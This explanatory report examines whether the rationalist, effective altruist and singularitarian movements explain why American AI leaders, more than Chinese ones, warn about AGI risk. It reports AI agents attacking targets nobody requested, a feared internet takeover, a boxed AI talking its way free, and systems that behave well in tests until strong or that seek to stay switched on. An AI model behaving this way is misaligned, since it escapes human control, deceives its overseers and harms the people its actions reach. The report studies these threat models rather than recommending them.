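# Do intellectual lineages explain why Chinese and American tech elites differ on the risks of AGI?

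## What is the disagreement, and what would it take for a lineage to explain it?

Leaders of American AI companies often warn publicly that machines more capable than people could escape human control or even end humanity, while leaders of Chinese AI companies rarely do. One proposed explanation is intellectual lineage, meaning the traceable line of people, texts and institutions through which a belief reached someone. The American companies developed close to three movements that worried about advanced AI: the rationalist community, effective altruism and singularitarianism. These movements barely reached China. On this account, Chinese founders drew on different science fiction and on an engineering culture with little interest in speculating about where a technology will lead.

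### The exchange of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, though not to halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments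 then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Three rivals backed him the same day, according to a timeline from the news site Axios reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs had already signed a letter on the possible need for an "option to buy time", which Reece (2026) quoted in July.

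On Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Guo's reply is clear evidence of an objection to Amodei's politics, but only weak evidence of disbelief in his forecast about AI. Besides making the forecast, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The reporter at the briefing asked about the slowdown and the remark about China in a single question, which 吴 and 曹 (2026) quoted in full for Xinhua's Chinese service in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*.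 Guo's phrase in Chinese was 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which could mean stories about a threat from AI, from China, or both.

The two governments did not line up with the two industries either. President Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Meanwhile, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just published an essay warning about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the essay named six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen put social stability first, then cyberthreats. Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction.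 Beijing also released an updated AI risk framework while rejecting the American plan. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the technology analyst Lian Jye Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China. If so, a pause designed by American firms would be unwelcome in Beijing, whatever anyone there thought about rogue AI.

The disagreement continued in December. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, described AI as an engineering system that people build and not an uncontrollable force of nature. Yet Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei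 worries about a similar danger, but Gao drew a different conclusion about the pace of research.

### Who and what the comparison covers

The American warnings came from the heads of AI companies. The Chinese replies came from a ministry, state media, a security minister and heads of research institutes, and none of these speakers runs an AI company. A fair comparison needs the same kind of person on both sides, so "tech elite" here means the founders, chief executives and senior researchers of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. This includes Amodei, Altman and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It excludes the general public and officials such as Guo, Chen and Trump.

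Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Many people expect AGI to become superintelligence quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links full recursive self-improvement to a greater risk of humans losing control.

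"Risk talk" means public statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, whether or not the speaker believes them. The category is wider than existential risk because it includes catastrophes that humanity would survive, such as a hijacked internet and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

People mean different things by AGI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. The difference between countries may be larger. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collects the views of a dozen specialists, including Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside software. Someone who expects AGI to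 arrive slowly can take it seriously and still see no reason to expect an abrupt loss of control.

Scholars have worked on this vocabulary problem for years. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, records 14 rounds of dialogue since 2019 between a Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution in Washington. During that time, each side has published three reports on AI terminology.

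In this report, "the three networks" means the rationalist community, effective altruism (EA) and singularitarianism. The rationalist community formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and focuses on clear reasoning and the danger from advanced AI. EA uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and much of its money and talent went to AI risk. Singularitarianism is the belief that machine intelligence will soon transform the human condition, and that people should work to make this go well. The networks share some members and ideas, but someone can belong to one and dislike the others.

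People can also worry about AI risk while distancing themselves from others who do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticized "doomerism", by which he meant partly a belief that doom is inevitable and partly a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. How people describe themselves is therefore a poor guide to their intellectual lineage, and a test of lineage has to rest on documented contact: who read what, who worked with whom, who funded what, and when.

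### The hypotheses

The lineage explanation bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately.

- The three networks produced American risk talk.
- The weakness of the networks in China produced the absence of risk talk there.
- The science fiction that each elite read shaped what it expects from intelligent machines.
- An engineering-first culture, which treats technology as something to build, deploy and fix, makes Chinese founders less inclined to take machine takeover seriously.
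- The two elites believe much the same things and differ mainly in what they say.

Neither of the claims about the two countries implies the other. Yudkowsky's readers could have led American executives to talk about extinction while Chinese executives kept quiet for other reasons, such as fear of displeasing the government. In that case, a flourishing rationalist community in Beijing would have changed little. The American executives might also have come to their fears on their own, from watching their models.

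Some of the specialists in Thompson's article hold versions of these hypotheses. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks Western AI builders were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when young. His example is Iain M. Banks, whose novels show a happy civilization that intelligent machines help to run. That would explain why someone wants to build AGI, but it is a weaker explanation of why the same person fears it. To explain the fear, the science-fiction hypothesis would need either other books or a different reading of Banks.

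Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says Americans fit every incident and breakthrough into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders do not start from the conclusion that it is. His remark about China may not apply to company founders. If he is right, the same event will alarm one group more than the other. Amodei's stated reasons, a rogue swarm and faster progress, are recent events, but an intellectual lineage could still have influenced how he interpreted them.

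Each of these hypotheses also has to explain the disagreement better than circumstances do. Qian suggests that each country imagines the AI future that suits its strengths, which are plentiful chips in America and manufacturing in China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks that Chinese labs take AGI more seriously than most observers believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow safety work that American labs have already done. A founder in that position might accept that the danger is real but feel no duty to say so publicly.

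### Belief, attention, speech and action

People who argue about the two elites often confuse what someone believes with how often they think about it, what they say, and what they do.

A founder can believe that AGI is possible without believing that it is near, and that it is near without believing that it is dangerous. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese lab, both state AGI as a goal, according to Chorzempa, and Thompson mentions a leaked transcript in which Liang told investors about his commitment to AGI. These statements show ambition but leave open whether the labs' leaders fear AGI.

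People can also differ in how much attention they give the risk. Two people may each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but one thinks about it every morning and the other only when an interviewer asks. Sheehan's contrast is largely about attention. Members of a network can raise attention to the risk without changing anyone's estimate, simply by bringing it up repeatedly.

Public statements can understate or overstate what people believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Mok, who quotes both, thinks the leaders' concern must be real at some level, but adds that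 competition, money and politics also influence what they say in public.

Action is the hardest to interpret. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that the American companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. But Kanchwala reported that Amodei and Altman said later that year that their companies had slowed internal development. Even executives who keep racing may believe the technology is dangerous, because they may fear a rival's version of it more.

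A small calculation shows how much hangs on separating belief from speech. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that only believers warn. Then the share of executives who warn is the share who believe multiplied by the share of believers who speak:

share who warn = share who believe × share of believers who speak

If 6% of a country's AI executives publicly warn about the risks of AGI, perhaps 60% are worried and a tenth of those speak out, or perhaps 12% are worried and half of those speak out. The public record is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether most of the elite is worried or only a small minority.

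People who warn without believing make it worse. They may want attention, regulation that hurts smaller rivals, or the goodwill of worried employees. Global Times attributes the September warnings to a motive of this kind, the wish to keep a dominant market position. The formula then needs a second term:

share who warn = (share who believe × share of believers who speak) + (share who do not believe × share of non-believers who warn anyway)

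| Invented case | Believe | Believers who speak | Non-believers who warn | Total who warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread but silent worry | 60% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Rare but outspoken worry | 12% | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| Mostly insincere warnings | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

In the last row, believers contribute 2 percentage points and non-believers 4, so two out of three warnings are insincere.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Suppose, again with invented figures and only sincere warnings, that 48% of American executives warn and 6% of Chinese executives do. This eightfold gap could come entirely from speech, if 60% believe in both countries but 80% of believers speak in America and 10% in China. It could come entirely from belief, if half of believers speak in both countries but 96% believe in America and 12% in China. It could also come from both, if 60% believe and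 80% of believers speak in America, against 12% and 50% in China. Belief would then differ fivefold and speech 1.6-fold. All three explanations produce the same number of public warnings, so choosing between them takes separate evidence about belief, such as private remarks or anonymous surveys, rather than a more careful count.

A lineage can affect what executives believe about AI risk or whether they talk about it. The three networks may have convinced some executives that AI is dangerous. They may also have given executives who already thought so a vocabulary, an audience and colleagues who would take them seriously. So even if the two elites turned out to hold the same beliefs, lineage could partly explain why only one of them talks about the danger.

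### Selection and influence

Suppose members of the three networks do worry more about AGI than other people in AI. This might be because belonging to a network made them worry (influence), or because people who were already worried joined (selection).

How much the network explains depends on whether it made its members worried (influence) or attracted people who would have worried anyway (selection). In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 belong to a network and 15 of them are worried, or 75%. Of the 80 outsiders, 20 are worried, or 25%. A survey taken today would find these numbers in either case, but the two cases differ in what would have happened without the network. If the whole gap was due to influence, the 20 members would have worried at the same rate as the outsiders, so only 5 of them would be worried and the total would fall from 35 to 25. If it was all due to selection,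 the same 35 people would still be worried.

Worrying about AGI and joining the effective altruists could also have a common cause. Working on the largest models, or living in San Francisco, could lead someone both to worry and to go to parties where they meet effective altruists. In that case, neither would have caused the other.

Selection can still affect who makes up an elite. A network that changes nobody's views may help worried people find one another, raise money and start a company, which then attracts more people like them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Such selection by an employer would make Anthropic's staff more worried than the field at large even if nobody there changed a colleague's mind. China could have proportionally as many worried researchers but no such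 company for them to join.

Three kinds of evidence can help to pull selection and influence apart.

Dated early writings show the order of events. If a founder wrote about dangerous AI before meeting anyone from the networks or reading their texts, their influence cannot explain how the belief began, though it may have strengthened it later. If contact came first, influence is possible but not proven. Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper from 2016, supports the later date, and it is better evidence than his recollection because nobody could have adjusted it to fit later events. But it doesn't show when he first encountered the networks' ideas, which is also needed to establish the order. A lack of early writings is less useful as evidence, because many people hold opinions for years without writing them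 down.

People who move between countries offer another test. A researcher who trains in California and then founds a company in Beijing has the same reading and old friends but works in a new setting. If the researcher warned about AGI before the move and continues to afterward, that supports lineage as an explanation. If the warnings stop, the likely cause is the new setting, with its different government, investors and customers. But the move may have changed only the consequences of speaking openly, so private remarks from before and after are better evidence than public ones. People who move are also unusual, and a handful of them cannot represent a whole elite.

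Differences within one country are probably the best evidence available. China and America differ in so many ways that almost any theory could explain a contrast between them. Within either country, the government, the language and much of the market are roughly the same for everyone, while ties to the networks vary from person to person. If lineage explains how executives talk about risk, American executives with close ties should warn earlier and more often than those without, and the few Chinese executives with such ties should differ from their peers in the same way. If Americans with no ties warn just as much, something other than lineage explains the warnings.

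## How did these movements reach the founders of American AI companies?

Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had contact with the three networks before or around the time they started their companies. The evidence includes conference programs, investments, acknowledgements, grants and an engagement. The ideas are decades older than the companies.

### The intelligence explosion, 1965 to 1999

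The central argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he added that the machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

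Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and turned the argument into a warning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end soon afterward. He called this event the Singularity and listed human extinction among its possible results.

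Vinge gave reasons to doubt that anyone could contain or prevent superhuman machine intelligence. If people locked up a machine that thought a million times faster than they did, each minute of their time would give it almost two years to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer a version without them. He argued that a legal ban would also fail, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbade it would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

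These ideas appealed to the Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists who wanted to overcome aging, scarcity and other natural limits. The Observer (1995) described them as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, led by the British-born Max More. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which takes its list of members from Wikipedia, subscribers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In September 1998 Vinge answered questions from the list as part of a debate about the Singularity that also included Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The two best-known writers on AI risk were therefore discussing the subject together 16 years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, though the debate doesn't establish which of them influenced the other.

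Yudkowsky, then 19, wanted less talk and more action, and in April 1999 he announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the Extropians lacked the resources to do anything, and that his list would bring together poor enthusiasts and "the vaguely altruistic Internet tycoon". The enthusiasts would learn pragmatism, and the tycoons would absorb some of the vision. He expected to relax the entry requirements for millionaires because he thought singularitarians had more brains than money.

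The charter also excluded debate about whether a given future was desirable. At this stage singularitarianism was a plan to build superintelligence. In September 1999 Yudkowsky asked in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) how the Extropy Institute and a similar organization had found their first funders. The next year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Over the following years he came to believe that a self-improving AI would be disastrous unless its builders got its goals right beforehand, a problem he called "Friendly AI".

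### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

In May 2007 the Singularity Institute announced a $400,000 matching drive, backed by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reports that Kurzweil joined the institute's board around the same time. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts Thiel's total giving above $1.6 million and says he supplied half of the $400,000, but the site, run for longevity enthusiasts, is a weak source for either figure.

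Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute also founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists each year's speakers, and several of them were later involved in the companies.

| Year | Speaker | Subject | Connection to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nick Bostrom | AI and existential risks | Wrote the book that Musk and Altman recommended |
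| 2010 | Demis Hassabis | Neuroscience and machine learning as a route to AGI | Co-founded DeepMind that year |
| 2010 | Shane Legg | Universal measures of intelligence | Co-founded DeepMind that year |
| 2011, 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | The individual, society and the universe; metaphysics | Invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 2012 | Luke Muehlhauser | The promise and peril of the Singularity | Read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts; sat on Anthropic's board |
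| 2012 | "Olah", on a panel of Thiel Fellows | Not given | Almost certainly Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic |

Speaking at a Singularity Summit is evidence that someone had contact with these movements, but not that they agreed with them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both spoke at Summits but were skeptical of the Singularity. Many talks were about aging, brains or economic growth.

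The founders' later contact with Yudkowsky's ideas came mostly through writing. He blogged at Overcoming Bias alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong. Kurzweil was far more famous and also believed in the Singularity, but he never created a movement of this kind. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant asked Metz why. Metz, a journalist, was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out to create a community worried about AGI and had succeeded. Yudkowsky probably succeeded in part because he gave readers a problem to work on and a place to discuss it, while Kurzweil gave them a forecast.

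### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave these arguments a systematic form and the imprint of Oxford University Press. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent. A very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including one that its builders specified badly.
2. Most goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goals unchanged.
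3. A system that improves quickly could become more powerful than everyone else before anyone corrects it.
4. A system that is still weak has reason to behave well until it is strong, so good behavior in tests proves little.

The conclusion is that people need to solve the control problem before they build superintelligence. The second step had circulated at the Summits for years. Stephen Omohundro, who developed it, lectured there on self-improving AI in 2007.

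Bostrom's book had a mixed reception. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) was a sympathetic review by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who later went to work at OpenAI. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. One of them, Oren Etzioni, referred to a "Frankenstein complex".

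Some singularitarians objected too. Goertzel (2015), who had spoken at four Summits in a row and was trying to build AGI himself, criticized both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*. Singularitarian ideas could therefore lead people to hope for superintelligence as easily as to fear it, and the fear came from a narrower group around Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### Effective altruism turns to AI

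Effective altruists compare causes by how much is at stake, how little others are doing and how much an extra dollar or hour would achieve. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so even a small reduction in its probability can look better than curing a disease. In 2010 almost nobody was working to prevent extinction from AI, so the cause also looked neglected.

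Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, resisted this reasoning at first. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that everything he knew about the issue came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the Singularity Institute's president. He already believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

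The comments under his post contain an early version of the debate that later led people to move large sums of money. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, compared work on existential risk to voting. A vote in a swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable. If a project has the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it reduces the expected risk by 1 in a billion. With 7 billion people alive, that equals seven lives saved in expectation, before counting any future generations.

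Karnofsky replied that he had no basis for estimating the institute's chance of success. A small probability alone did not bother him, and he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He compared donating to a "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger makes a claim with stakes so large that even a tiny probability of its being true seems to justify handing over your wallet. In January 2012 he said he still stood by his post.

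GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* later used Bostrom's book to explain the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and in 2016 Karnofsky said publicly that he had changed his mind about AI risk. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and was financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million for Yudkowsky's institute. Beckstead investigated the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

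Karnofsky is one of the clearest cases of someone whose views these movements changed, rather than someone they attracted because he already agreed. He named the texts that introduced him to the problem, at first rejected their authors' recommendations, and came closer to their views over several years. The rapid progress of machine learning in those years and his conversations with people who built it also helped change his mind.

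### DeepMind

Shane Legg was part of these movements before DeepMind existed. He worked for Goertzel's AI company around 2000, and in 2023 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had shaped his expectations about AI around the time he worked there. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition of intelligence. According to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, he won the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize for this work.

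Legg developed the definition with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who also spoke at a Summit. It scores an agent by how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of (2^−K × the agent's expected reward in that environment)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with K = 10 has eight times the weight of one with K = 13. The formula doesn't cap intelligence at the human level, so a superintelligence would score higher than humans on the same scale. Legg also argued in the thesis that even a small chance of truly intelligent machines made it prudent to prepare for them. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

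Legg and Hassabis met as researchers at University College London. Accounts of how they reached Thiel differ slightly. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), following The New York Times, reports that the pitch took place at a party in Thiel's home. Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess and the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Both accounts could be true if the party accompanied the conference. The conference program confirms that Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010, but the evidence for the introduction comes from later reporting.

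Thiel's motive for investing in DeepMind is uncertain. The biographer Sebastian Mallaby, as summarized in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, with championing DeepMind when most investors thought AI was a dead end. On that account, the investment was a contrarian bet for profit. But Nosek was also among the donors who backed a 2011 fundraising drive for the Singularity Institute, so it is hard to separate the profit motive from the singularitarian one.

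Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, sought out Yudkowsky in 2009 after reading his essays. His fund invested in DeepMind only after the first round, although people often describe him and Thiel as the company's original funders. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that the fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. A stake of that size would give him access to the founders but little control over them.

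Legg was worried about AGI before Thiel and Tallinn invested, so they can't have taught him to worry, though they did help him build a laboratory. The networks could still have influenced him through Kurzweil and Goertzel.

### OpenAI

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A few months later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

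In his post, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine would not need to be evil to kill everyone. It could do so while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources that people need. He compared this to people washing their hands because they don't want bacteria in the way, not because they hate them. He also expected that with software that improves itself, progress would look slow and then suddenly "go vertical".

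These are recognizably Good's and Bostrom's arguments, but Altman mentioned sources of his own. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he saw programs reach their targets in ways nobody had predicted. An adviser there told him that brain research suggested a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. So Bostrom may have organized a worry Altman already had.

In the second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers disconnected from networks, that a human should approve each round of self-improvement, and that outsiders should review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidents, and referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky had made those experiments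 famous by playing an imprisoned AI and persuading people to release him.

The post ends with thanks to seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. The list also includes Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei was working at the time in the Californian laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. The acknowledgement shows that he was discussing superhuman AI in the company of leading rationalists and effective altruists by early 2015, a year before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It does not show what any of the seven changed in the drafts, or whether they agreed with what they read.

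Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founders' private messages public. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the messages remain the best record of what the founders said to one another. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Since it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

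Vinge had made the same argument about competition in 1993. The resemblance alone does not prove that Altman had read him, since anyone who thinks about arms races could reach the same conclusion.

The email matches Altman's public posts, which counts against the idea that he invented his worry for an audience. But it is imperfect evidence of his private beliefs, because Musk was already well known for fearing AI and Altman had a reason to sound concerned if he wanted Musk's support. A month later, Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would build the first AGI. He proposed a board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz, whose money financed Open Philanthropy. Musk agreed to the plan, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, but OpenAI did not end up with that board.

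Much of the private fear was about Hassabis. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that he came up constantly in the court documents, including in one message whose writer saw a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed him down. Fear that a rival will control AGI differs from fear that nobody will control it, and it doesn't require having read Bostrom. But it does assume that AGI would be powerful enough to give its owner control of the future, which was one of the networks' central claims.

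The rationalists soon objected to OpenAI's plan to share its technology widely. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a scenario in which someone invents a cheap nuclear device that tends to explode if its builder makes a mistake. The elites send instructions to every household so that no country can monopolize the device, and within a week the world is in ruins. Openness protects against a monopoly, but it makes matters worse if the technology is dangerous even in well-meaning hands.

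OpenAI's founders read the essay. Someone forwarded it to Musk, and on January 2, 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about the scenario it described. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits rather than the science. Musk replied "Yup". The essay's argument went from a rationalist blog to the company's private deliberations within about two weeks. It is unusual to be able to trace an argument this way, though Sutskever may have held this view before he read the essay.

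In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with another director, would oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It had initially disagreed with OpenAI about openness, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

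OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. In a discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had gone through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have had to look for new investors sooner. Another participant wondered whether it would have achieved enough by then to attract Microsoft's billion dollars.

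### Anthropic

Anthropic had the closest personal ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its 2017 grant page that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. The siblings left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

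Later documents of this kind are scarce because Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, citing the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It left up a few that were already public or important to understanding a grant. A missing disclosure after that date is therefore not evidence that there was no relationship.

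Anthropic's early money came largely from people in or near the movement. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The investors probably chose Anthropic because they shared a worry about AI, but they may also have expected to make a great deal of money, and those who kept their shares did.

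People from these movements also helped govern Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who had moved from Yudkowsky's institute to Open Philanthropy, sat on its board until 2024. Christiano was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, and another early trustee ran an effective altruist organization. Karnofsky joined the company's staff in 2025.

Anthropic's leaders have since distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Her statement doesn't contradict the record, since she could marry the movement's leading grantmaker without calling herself an effective altruist, but it omits most of what mattered in the company's origins. The label had also become a liability after Bankman-Fried's fraud, so the company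 had a reason to avoid it whatever its leaders believed.

The worry remained after the label changed. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Securities law rewards companies for listing everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how strongly the founders believe it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer who donated to the Singularity Institute in 2011, thought the filing played down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he found only brief mentions of existential risk and an effort to sound like a normal company. He also noted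 that the founders will largely keep control of Anthropic after the sale.

### What the networks supplied

The three companies are not independent cases. Tallinn invested in two of them, Karnofsky had a formal role at two, and Amodei helped with Altman's posts, worked at OpenAI and then founded a competitor. If one small circle spread the worry to all three, their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence that the danger is real. The lineage explanation would also predict that agreement.

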